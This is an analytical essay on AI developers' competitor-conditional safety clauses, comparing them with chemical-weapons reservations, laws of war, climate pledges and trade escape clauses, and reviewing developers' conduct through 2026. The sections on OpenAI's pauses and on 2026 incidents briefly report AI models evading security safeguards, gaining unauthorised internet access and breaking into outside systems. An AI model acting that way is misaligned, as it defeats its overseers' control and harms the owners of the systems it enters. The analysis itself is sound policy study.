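In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, strategic bombing and poison gas. He found that the culture of the armed forces explained the pattern of restraint better than the strength of the rules or the balance of military advantage did. Each service tended to break the rule that restricted what it did best. The German navy valued submarine attacks on trade, and Britain's air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. By contrast,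 most army officers on both sides thought of gas as a nuisance that complicated the kind of war they wanted to fight.

If the same holds for AI developers, the wording of a clause matters less than what the company is organised to do. A developer that rewards teams only for meeting release dates would probably evade even an unconditional promise.

### Whether a taboo mattered

Fear of retaliation and military preferences might explain the restraint in Europe without a norm, but Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence, in its usual sense of rational calculation, cannot explain the non-use of chemical weapons without a substantial normative element.

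Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that leaders singled out gas for pledges about first use because people already regarded it as illegitimate and uncivilised. Enemies could also retaliate in kind with high explosives and incendiary bombs, but leaders did not exchange such pledges about those weapons. On his view, threats to retaliate with gas relied on the existing norm against it, and repeating them reminded everyone that gas was special.

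If Price is right, the ban could have shaped the military culture that Legro treats as the explanation. Officers may have disliked gas partly because it was disreputable, and an army that never expects to use a weapon will not train much with it or promote people for mastering it.

The Pacific war offers some evidence of restraint without fear of retaliation. By early 1945 Japan had little ability to answer a gas attack on American troops, and gas would have been effective against the Japanese soldiers fighting from tunnels on Iwo Jima. The United States did not use it there, despite suffering more than 20,000 casualties. Worry about retaliation against China, a shortage of gas munitions where they were needed, and Roosevelt's own revulsion could all have contributed, so the case does not clearly show the effect of the taboo.

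But the taboo against using gas could hardly have grown up around a rule with so many reservations if it had depended on being unconditional. The reservations concerned what a state would do after a breach, and none suggested that first use was acceptable. What Bicchieri calls the normative expectation, that nobody should use gas first, remained clear.

### From a right to reply to an absolute ban

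The norm's worst test after 1945 was the war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq, which had joined the Protocol with a reservation, used mustard gas and nerve agents extensively in the 1980s, although Iran had not used gas first. Iran could have claimed a right to reply in kind, but it is not known to have used gas on anything like the same scale. Zanders recounts that in 1987 the Protocol became the legal basis for a system under which the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks. According to NTI, a conference in Paris reaffirmed the ban in January 1989. Other governments did not conclude from Iraq's violations that gas had become acceptable.

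Governments then abandoned the condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, commits each member "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, whatever others do. The 1972 convention on biological weapons contains the same words. Zanders reports that most states that had reserved a right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn the reservation to avoid contradicting the newer treaties. NTI still lists 23 countries that have not, including the United States and China, but both have joined the 1993 Convention, so the old reservation gives them little room to retaliate with chemical weapons.

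This history suggests that a conditional rule can be a step toward an unconditional one. The condition probably made it easier for Britain, the Soviet Union and others to join. By the time governments debated a complete ban, they had lived with the partial one for more than sixty years.

States that had reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons did not give it up merely because the norm against using them had grown stronger. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would renounce even retaliation once a treaty banning chemical weapons took effect. That treaty, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, requires members to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors. Bush's promise to give up retaliation was therefore itself conditional on a treaty that would give the United States better evidence about other countries' weapons.

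Absolute wording has not worked without evidence of compliance, and sometimes not even with it. The biological weapons convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining. Syria joined the chemical weapons convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

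### Reciprocity across many wars

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) is a statistical study of how well countries kept the treaties that regulate conduct in war. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, New Rambler Review's review of the book that grew out of this work, the data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991 and divide each war into pairs of opponents. Morrow rated each side's compliance on nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

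He found that reciprocity was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty. His explanation resembles the role of expectations in the assurance game. Ratification gives both sides a shared belief that each will follow the rules, and the threat of a response in kind supports that belief when self-control fails. Morrow (2014) adds that some violations are noise, meaning that individual soldiers break rules their government intends to keep. The other side may still respond to these violations.

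Morrow found lower compliance on issues where individuals have more opportunity to commit violations. A frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner in a second, but a gas attack needs supplies, trained units and approval from commanders. AI safeguards also differ in how easily one person can violate them. Releasing a model without a filter usually takes a decision by management, whereas any engineer under pressure can test a model carelessly. A rival that discovers the careless test may not know whether management approved it or an engineer acted alone.

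Morrow also found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to other governments' behaviour. He interprets a democracy's ratification as a signal of its intentions. A promise appears to be more informative when whoever made it would have trouble ignoring it at home. Frontier developers are not democracies, but some have staff, customers and regulators who can punish them for breaking a promise.

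The study supports the defenders' belief that mutual commitment and the prospect of a response can sustain restraint. It does not compare reservations with unconditional promises, so it cannot show whether stating the condition helped. States also choose which treaties to ratify, and a democracy may ratify a rule because it already intends to keep it. In that case, the treaty is more a sign of good behaviour than a cause of it. When both sides in a war behave badly, they may be reacting to the desperation of the war as well as to each other.

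### The European Union's offer of 30%

Most examples so far let a party do worse if others do. Climate policy has many promises to do better if others do, which correspond to matching-up clauses. In March 2007, European Union leaders committed the bloc to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30% cut if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

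The EU's 20% target was unconditional, and its conditional offer of 30% was supposed to encourage others to raise their own targets. At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, governments failed to agree on binding targets. The EU repeated its offer in 2010 and 2012, but it never declared that others had met the condition and never adopted 30% as its target for 2020.

Meanwhile, deeper cuts had become cheaper. The European Commission estimated in May 2010 that, because of the recession, meeting the 20% target would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from €70 billion. A 30% cut would cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the EU had originally been prepared to pay for 20%. Several governments wanted to go ahead without waiting for others, but Poland, which depended heavily on coal, blocked moves towards deeper cuts. The condition gave opponents a respectable reason to stay at 20%,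 which cost alone might not have given them.

EU emissions had fallen by about a quarter by 2019, and by about 31% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Renewable energy, carbon pricing and slow growth all contributed. The EU easily met its unconditional target, but the conditional offer had no visible effect. Perhaps other countries would have promised even less without it, though nobody has found a way to show that.

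Australia promised to cut emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020, and by 15% or 25% if other countries did enough. In 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent government body, concluded that others had done enough for Australia to go beyond 5%, but the government kept the 5% target. Having an outside body judge whether a condition has been met makes little difference if the government that set the condition can ignore the judgement.

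Conditional pledges have nonetheless become common. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) counts more than 120 countries whose pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement depend partly on money or on other countries' ambition. Indonesia, for instance, promised a 29% reduction on its own and 40% with international support. A request for support differs from an offer to match rivals, because a poor country may lack the means to do more by itself.

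### What the public makes of conditions

Few people say they want their own country to do less about climate change when others fail to act, as conditional cooperators would. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries. On average, 79% of respondents wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less, and 21% wanted to do only as much as others. In a World Bank survey of 16 countries, 86% favoured action whether or not other governments reached an agreement.

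Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries' use stayed the same, 64 if they made small cuts, and above 70 if they made large ones. But the average did not fall when other countries used more. A few respondents wanted the United States to follow those countries' example, and about as many wanted it to compensate by cutting more.

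The sample came from an online work platform and included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the same asymmetry appeared among supporters of both parties. This asymmetry contrasts with the public-goods experiments described earlier, in which many people matched low contributions as well as high ones. Participants in those experiments lost money when others gave less, whereas survey respondents had no money at stake. People who have made no sacrifice also have none to withdraw, and climate policy gives people reasons to continue alone, such as cleaner air.

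The respondents wanted to punish countries that broke their word. Only 3% thought the United States should respond to a polluter by burning more fossil fuel, but 48% wanted to criticise it publicly and 37% wanted to cut off trade. Support for public criticism rose to 59%, and for cutting off trade to 51%, if the polluter had signed a treaty rather than only stated an intention. A relaxation clause is the equivalent of burning more fossil fuel, the response that hardly anyone chose. The public might prefer developers to expose a careless rival or refuse to do business with it.

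Other surveys find more support for reciprocity. Aklin and colleagues cite one study in which people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States cared what other countries did, mainly out of fairness, and another in which Scandinavians valued reciprocity more than North Americans did. Public opinion also does not reliably predict policy. Tingley and Tomz themselves wonder why governments do so little if their citizens favour acting alone.

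Of the evidence in this section, the experiments by Aklin and colleagues come closest to testing how others react to a published condition. In October 2021, the researchers surveyed more than 10,000 people in ten countries with high emissions. Each person said how much their country should cut emissions. They later read about another country's hypothetical pledge, which the researchers had tailored to their answer, and could then revise that answer.

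Consider someone in Brazil who had chosen 40%. She might read that China had pledged 40% regardless of others, or 30% regardless plus another 10% if others agreed to the same. The totals are equal, but people who read the partly conditional version wanted smaller cuts at home than those who read the firm one. She might instead read about a firm 40% with a conditional 10% on top. That did not raise ambition either. Only a firm pledge above the person's own figure did, and the effect was slight. (A coding error forced the researchers to exclude the German respondents from this experiment.)

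The first comparison resembles a developer making part of an existing commitment conditional, as a relaxation clause does. The second resembles adding a matching-up clause to a floor. Making a firm promise conditional did some harm, and adding a conditional promise had no visible benefit. The reason is unclear. People may have doubted the other country's commitment, as critics of relaxation clauses would expect, or they may just have been reacting to the lower number they saw first.

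People judged conditions on their own country's pledges more favorably, at least when the pledges were ambitious. Making the last 10 percentage points of an ambitious pledge conditional raised support by about 5 points, but doing the same to a modest pledge reduced support. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to domestic audiences. An AI developer's conditional clause may likewise reassure its investors more than it influences its competitors.

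Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, found that countries set stronger climate targets at the 2021 Glasgow summit if their closest political partners had already submitted strong ones under the Paris Agreement. Friendly countries may choose similar targets for similar reasons, so the partners' targets may not have caused the later ones. Still, the partners' targets came earlier, which is some encouragement for an AI developer willing to go first.

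### From governments to companies

It would be hard to write a relaxation clause as narrow as the gas reservations. If Germany had used gas against Britain, Britain would have been free to use it against Germany and its allies, but not against Sweden. A developer cannot lower its safeguards only towards the rival that dropped them, so lowering them also makes people less safe in countries whose companies have kept theirs.

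Conditional restraint also did little for people outside the bargain. Ethiopia could not retaliate, and nobody carried out the threats made on China's behalf. *Pressing at the Limits* points out that Roosevelt's pledge covered only members of the anti-Axis military coalition. It did nothing for the Jews whom Germany was murdering, many of them with poison gas. The developers' clauses leave most people whom an AI model might harm in a similar position, since they have no models of their own to threaten anyone with.

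States also differ from companies in how long their promises last. Britain's reservation stayed the same for decades, which gave other governments time to learn what it meant, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in six months. A state can rarely leave the competition, but a company can go bankrupt or change owners, and new companies that have promised nothing can enter. These differences make it harder for developers to form expectations about each other than it was for the governments Morrow studied.

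Developers have one advantage over the delegates who signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925. The delegates had no inspectors, so only a war would show them which governments had signed in good faith. A company can let outsiders examine its safeguards now, before any rival has relaxed its own. Governments needed that kind of evidence before they gave up their right to retaliate with gas, and developers may well need it before they drop the conditions on their own restraint.

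## What AI developers have done since the clauses appeared

OpenAI published its relaxation clause in April 2025. Critics of such clauses would expect safety commitments to have weakened across the industry since then, with companies pointing to one another when weakening theirs, and at least one company to have eventually used its clause. Defenders would expect the clauses to have stayed mostly unused, and rivals to have held back when one company did. The record up to December 2026 gives each side some support. Several companies loosened their written commitments in 2025 and early 2026, but later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work on their most advanced models.

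### Looser wording in 2025

While SaferAI was comparing safety frameworks, xAI revised its own in August 2025 and Google DeepMind did so in September. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new texts and found weaker commitments in both revisions. In February xAI had committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it might give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may notify" them.

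Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds less precise. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but now refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added the provision on competitors' models described earlier.

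That provision is the only change on SaferAI's list that concerns competitors. Google DeepMind may have followed OpenAI's example, since the provision came five months after OpenAI's clause and also relies on marginal risk. But Google DeepMind had written in February 2025, before OpenAI published anything similar, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did, and Anthropic's footnote was even older.

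The evidence supports the excuse claim less well, because Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either xAI or Google DeepMind for loosening their commitments. If a company can loosen its commitments without giving a reason, it gains little from having one ready. The criticism that a good excuse would avert, *e* in the earlier model, may have been small to begin with.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, so weaker wording does not prove weaker safeguards. They contrast these two revisions with Anthropic's third version, which came with a long public explanation. Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons but described it only in general terms. None of the three companies appears to have cited a rival's relaxation clause.

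### No known use of a relaxation clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a relaxation clause by early December 2026. Anthropic replaced its clause in February, apparently without having used it. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the company had used it openly. But Google DeepMind's provision and OpenAI's ordinary release decisions involve no such separate procedure, so competitors' conduct may have influenced some releases without anyone outside the companies knowing.

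Leaving a clause unused is a sign of restraint only if the company had a chance to use it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival's release has ever met OpenAI's condition. Suppose critics think OpenAI would use its clause in 80% of such cases, and defenders think it would in 20%. If there had definitely been one such case, non-use would be four times as likely on the defenders' view as on the critics'. But if there was only a one in four chance of a case, the probability of non-use would be 80% on the critics' view and 95% on the defenders', so non-use would be only weak evidence for the defenders' view.

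A defender of the clause could add that it may have kept rivals from releasing unprotected systems. That is possible, but OpenAI would also have stayed silent if no rival had wanted to release one, or if it had decided that responding wasn't worth the embarrassment.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to its clause. It paused some work in August. According to Lotz, it then delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That pause lasted into October.

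These pauses count against the view that a company with a relaxation clause will always put competition first. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors. But OpenAI's September pause came after its own model had misbehaved, whereas the clause concerns its response to a rival's carelessness. A company that has just lost control of a model has good reasons to stop regardless of its policy on competitors.

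The pauses also came late. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI became cautious only after the incidents its staff had feared.

### What Anthropic promised alone

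Anthropic provides better evidence about restraint that does not wait for others. On 12 September its chief executive proposed a three-step plan for slowing AI development. Under the plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), each company would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

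Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step. The second depends on the rest of the industry and, for some forms of coordination, on government support. The third depends on other countries. Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies should slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his view that pacing "will be limited by the lead" of US companies over authoritarian regimes, mainly China's. This resembles a competitor-conditional clause applied to countries, although Amodei wrote it in an essay, not in Anthropic's safety framework.

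OpenAI soon offered to match the unconditional part. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. This is the best example in the record of one company's promise prompting a similar one from another, and it happened without a matching-up clause. However, Altman gave up little by agreeing, because using outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a delay.

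It is also uncertain how much evaluators can restrain a company that invites them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, who sit alongside a bank's employees because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators either to earn much less than the engineers around them and eventually apply for jobs at the company, or to earn similar salaries funded by people who have invested in it. He also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

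Anthropic agreed in October to an outside assessment by METR, and the first results were not flattering. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR published findings in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's own acceleration test, but METR seems to have compared progress with and without AI's help, a comparison that does not count under that test.

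### The delay of November 2026

The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November will last at least six weeks, until January. Besides pausing general releases, the company held back full internal use of one advanced model. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

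Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Unlike a relaxation clause or a matching-up clause, this condition does not depend on what a rival does.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, much longer than the period Anthropic adopted on its own, though he said that period might grow. The Straits Times takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

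The following table separates what companies undertook without regard to competitors from what they left dependent on others.

| Measure | Who undertook or proposed it | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI said it would follow | No |
| Training pause after a model gained internet access | OpenAI | No |
| Delay of the next model to January or later | Anthropic | No, only on its own safety progress |
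| Waiting period of 14 days | Anthropic | No |
| Limits on the rate of AI progress | Proposed by Amodei | Yes, on other companies and governments |
| Restraint between the US and China | Proposed by Amodei | Yes, on both governments |

The measures that companies took alone were brief or required fairly little sacrifice. Those that could make a company lose its lead for years all depend on somebody else. This is what one would expect from conditional cooperators. It happened at a company whose safety framework no longer contains a relaxation clause, so the company evidently still thinks of its restraint as conditional.

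OpenAI's response in November was also weaker than its response in September. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay. According to Lotz, they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. They asked for common rules instead of matching Anthropic's delay.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

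Amodei believes that good conduct spreads through competition for staff. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He reports similar effects with customers and the media. He calls this a race to the top, and thinks it works best if the company setting the example is also in the lead.

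If he is right, an unconditional commitment has a benefit that the assurance game leaves out. A careful company would attract people its rivals also want, and the rivals would have to become more careful to compete for them. In the model from the first section, this would lower the payoff for relaxing alone, whatever the company's policy on competitors.

The evidence for this is Amodei's testimony. He names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, since it supports the strategy on which he founded Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give a rival a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection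 is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to build powerful AI.

SaferAI's scores suggest that companies have copied one another's practices only to a limited extent in their written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 18% across 12 frameworks. A company that adopted the best provisions already in use among the 12 would have scored 54%. That gap should be smaller if companies readily copied one another's good practices. For example, only Anthropic had a clearly defined executive in charge of the framework, and eight companies scored zero on that point. However, practices can spread without appearing in a framework, and recruits may care about things that SaferAI did not score.

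Amodei could make his claim testable by naming a few practices and when rivals adopted them. If rivals usually adopted a practice soon after job candidates turned them down, and companies that lost no candidates changed more slowly, competition for staff would be a plausible cause.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

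- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. They accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law, but committed to them without waiting. The accord is voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements and no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

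A promise that is only morally binding relies on normative expectations, because a company that breaks it faces only disapproval. The signing made those expectations more visible, because six companies publicly accepted the same duties on the same day. But their leaders disagreed about what they had accepted. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies taking responsibility for safety.

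Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a condition that would release one signatory if another broke its commitments. Companies that write competitor-conditional clauses into their own policies were therefore willing to sign commitments without one, at least where the duties did not limit their speed. The duties still had some substance. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had all scored zero on internal audit in SaferAI's comparison, so a team that checks the controls would add something to their published frameworks.

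### Why an economist expects the accord not to slow anyone

Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that such an accord can make AI safer but will not slow the race. In his model, three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Going faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out what all three have at stake, but each company considers only its own share of the loss.

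Let *V* be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A racing company accepts the month only if

*V* > *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later gains. *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the share of its expected payoff that comes from the prize. Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of one half. The right side is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three companies, a month's delay would be worthwhile whenever *V* exceeded *r*, or 0.25%, because no company would lose ground to a rival and the rule would take the whole loss into account.

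The companies therefore race even when delay would make them all much safer. In Gan's main scenario, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

The accord's audits don't change the inequality, so each company gains as much from speed as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Some of that benefit would disappear because the companies would feel safe enough to put 75% of their computing power into capabilities instead of 50%.

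Gan also models what happens when one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule. Although its rivals have not promised to reciprocate, they cut the share of their computing power devoted to capabilities from 50% to 35%, because each is now more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

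The numbers are meant to illustrate an argument, not to estimate real risks. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose *κ* so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. With a starting probability of 25%, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Another assumption matters more for the dispute about clauses, which is that each company in the model picks a level of spending on capabilities and keeps it, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. This rules out deterrence and assurance. The model gives good reason to doubt that a simple pledge to go slower would hold, but it doesn't test a promise to go slower for as long as others do. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results.

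### Incidents, elections and share prices

OpenAI's clause stayed the same through 2025, when companies loosened their commitments, and 2026, when they became more cautious. The clause is therefore unlikely to explain the shift, but several other events in 2026 could explain it.

The summer's incidents fit the timing best. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He urges every frontier company to act as if that breach had happened to it. Other companies had less serious incidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed outside systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta.

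The companies were also under political pressure to be cautious. When four AI leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, the US midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. The White House opposed new rules, but Sacks effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were after "regulatory capture". Anthropic's steps in November may have been partly a response to such challenges.

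Planned share offerings had mixed effects. Altman postponed OpenAI's, saying the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November, which Karpf had predicted would matter more to Amodei than his worries about AI, but it announced its delay less than a month later. Its shares had fallen below the offering price the week before, but were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for the delay.

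Anthropic dropped its relaxation clause in February and held back in the autumn, but that doesn't show that removing the clause made it more responsible. The incidents, the political pressure and the share offering all came in between, and Anthropic had weakened its other commitments when it dropped the clause. OpenAI also paused, with its clause still in place. The record shows only that a relaxation clause does not prevent a company from stopping when it is alarmed by its own models, and that companies can weaken their policies without a clause or an excuse. With so few developers, all under similar pressures, nobody can tell how much more or less careful they would have been if OpenAI had never published its clause.

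Anthropic will face a harder test in January 2027, when it decides whether to start training its next model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes its plan for a policy framework, due the same month, on how fast AI development should proceed. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will have to choose between following its stated condition, which concerns only its own safety work, and acting on the fear of falling behind that led it to rewrite its policy in February.

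## Which wordings limit the damage

Someone who finds both sides partly right could say that developers will watch their rivals whatever they publish, but that some clauses do more harm than others. On this middle view, five features of the wording matter:

- the direction (relaxing down or matching up)
- an unconditional floor
- a narrow trigger that outsiders can check
- a cost to the developer for using the clause
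- a statement that the lower standard is still wrong

Most of the theory about such wordings comes from trade. Almost all trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a promise, such as a low tariff on steel, without breaking the agreement.

### Why an escape has to cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma over tariffs. Pressure from domestic industries varies unpredictably, and neither government knows how much the other faces. In most years a government gains little by protecting an industry, but occasionally the pressure is so strong that the government would rather end the agreement for good than leave the industry exposed.

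Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 1 from raising a tariff in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis, and that losing the agreement would cost it 8 in future trade.

| Cost of using the escape clause | Ordinary year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Escapes and gains 1 | Escapes and gains 10 |
| 3 | Keeps its promise | Escapes, gains 7 and returns |
| 9 | Keeps its promise | Breaks the agreement, because that brings 2 and escaping only 1 |

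If the clause is free, both governments use it every year and the agreement achieves nothing. If it costs 9, they might as well not have it. When each government has a one-in-ten chance of a crisis every year, an agreement without a usable escape has only about a 12% chance of lasting ten years. Any cost between 1 and 8 keeps the governments honest in ordinary years and brings them back after a crisis. (The example treats the value of the agreement as fixed. In the full model, it falls as escapes become more frequent.)

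A government pays without being forced because paying shows its partners that it means to return to the agreement, and they tolerate the escape because they may need one themselves. The trade organisation only has to tell everyone who has paid. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, which supports the defenders' view that some developers would promise nothing without an escape clause.

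### Investigations and compensation

In the United States, an industry that wants protection under the escape clause petitions the International Trade Commission, a government agency. The agency investigates whether imports have substantially caused or threatened injury to the industry. If it finds they have, the president may grant protection for up to five years, with a possible extension of three. Of the 92 cases that began between 1975 and 1990, only 13 ended in protection, and another seven in adjustment assistance.

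The international rules followed American practice closely. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government had to show "serious injury" to an industry. It then had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments used the article only 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

Governments were no less protectionist than before, but they used less burdensome tools, above all antidumping duties, which have been the subject of more than 2,000 cases since 1970. An antidumping complaint accuses the exporter of selling at unfairly low prices, so the importing country owes no compensation. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they tried to encourage use of the escape clause again. They banned one substitute, "voluntary" limits by exporters on their own sales, and exempted countries that used the clause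 from owing compensation or facing retaliation for the first three years.

OpenAI can take competitors' models into account in its ordinary release decisions without meeting the clause's conditions. If the company found the clause embarrassing to use, it could often reach a similar result this way. Making the clause more burdensome to use would make this alternative more attractive, unless the same conditions applied to ordinary release decisions too.

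Exchange-rate agreements show how much the wording of a trigger matters. Under the Bretton Woods system, a country could devalue its currency if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term even economists could not define. Rosendorff and Milner blame this vagueness for frequent devaluations and limited cooperation. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became stricter over time about when members could adjust their rates. That made it more brittle, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. A trigger can therefore also be too narrow if members face pressures it doesn't cover.

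### Where AI safeguards differ from tariffs

A government uses a trade escape clause because of trouble at home, whereas a developer uses a relaxation clause because a rival has been careless. In the trade model, responding to another party's breach is punishment. Making a relaxation clause burdensome to use therefore discourages the developer from using it as a pretext, but also from responding to a real breach, which weakens whatever deterrence the clause provides. That loss of deterrence seems acceptable, since deterrence works poorly between AI developers anyway, for the reasons given earlier.

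An escape clause also has to make the party that uses it compensate those it harms. In trade, compensation goes to the countries that lose sales, and their governments negotiate it. Nobody negotiates for the people a filter protects from a biological attack, and a developer can decide that it owes nothing for using its own escape clause.

Escape clauses in trade agreements also allow only temporary suspensions. None of the AI developers' clauses for relaxing safeguards sets a deadline for restoring them, so the return to cooperation that makes a suspension worth tolerating may never come.

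### Four policies compared

The table applies the five features to OpenAI's April 2025 clause, the second and third versions of Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's provisions on competitors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, second version | Anthropic, third version | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Down | Down | Up | Down |
| Unconditional floor | None; must stay above the rival | None | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | None stated |
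| Trigger | Confirmed, but by OpenAI itself | A forecast is enough | Strong or clear evidence, judged by Anthropic | None |
| Cost of use | Public acknowledgement; evidence of stronger safeguards | Public acknowledgement; lobbying for regulation | Published analysis and board approval if it relies on marginal risk | None specific |
| Calls the lower standard wrong | Partly | Largely | Largely | Partly |

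OpenAI's trigger is harder to check than its announcement suggests. The announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually know little about one that a company keeps to itself. The clause also has no floor, since it does not exempt even OpenAI's strictest rule from adjustment. That rule is to halt development of a model with Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

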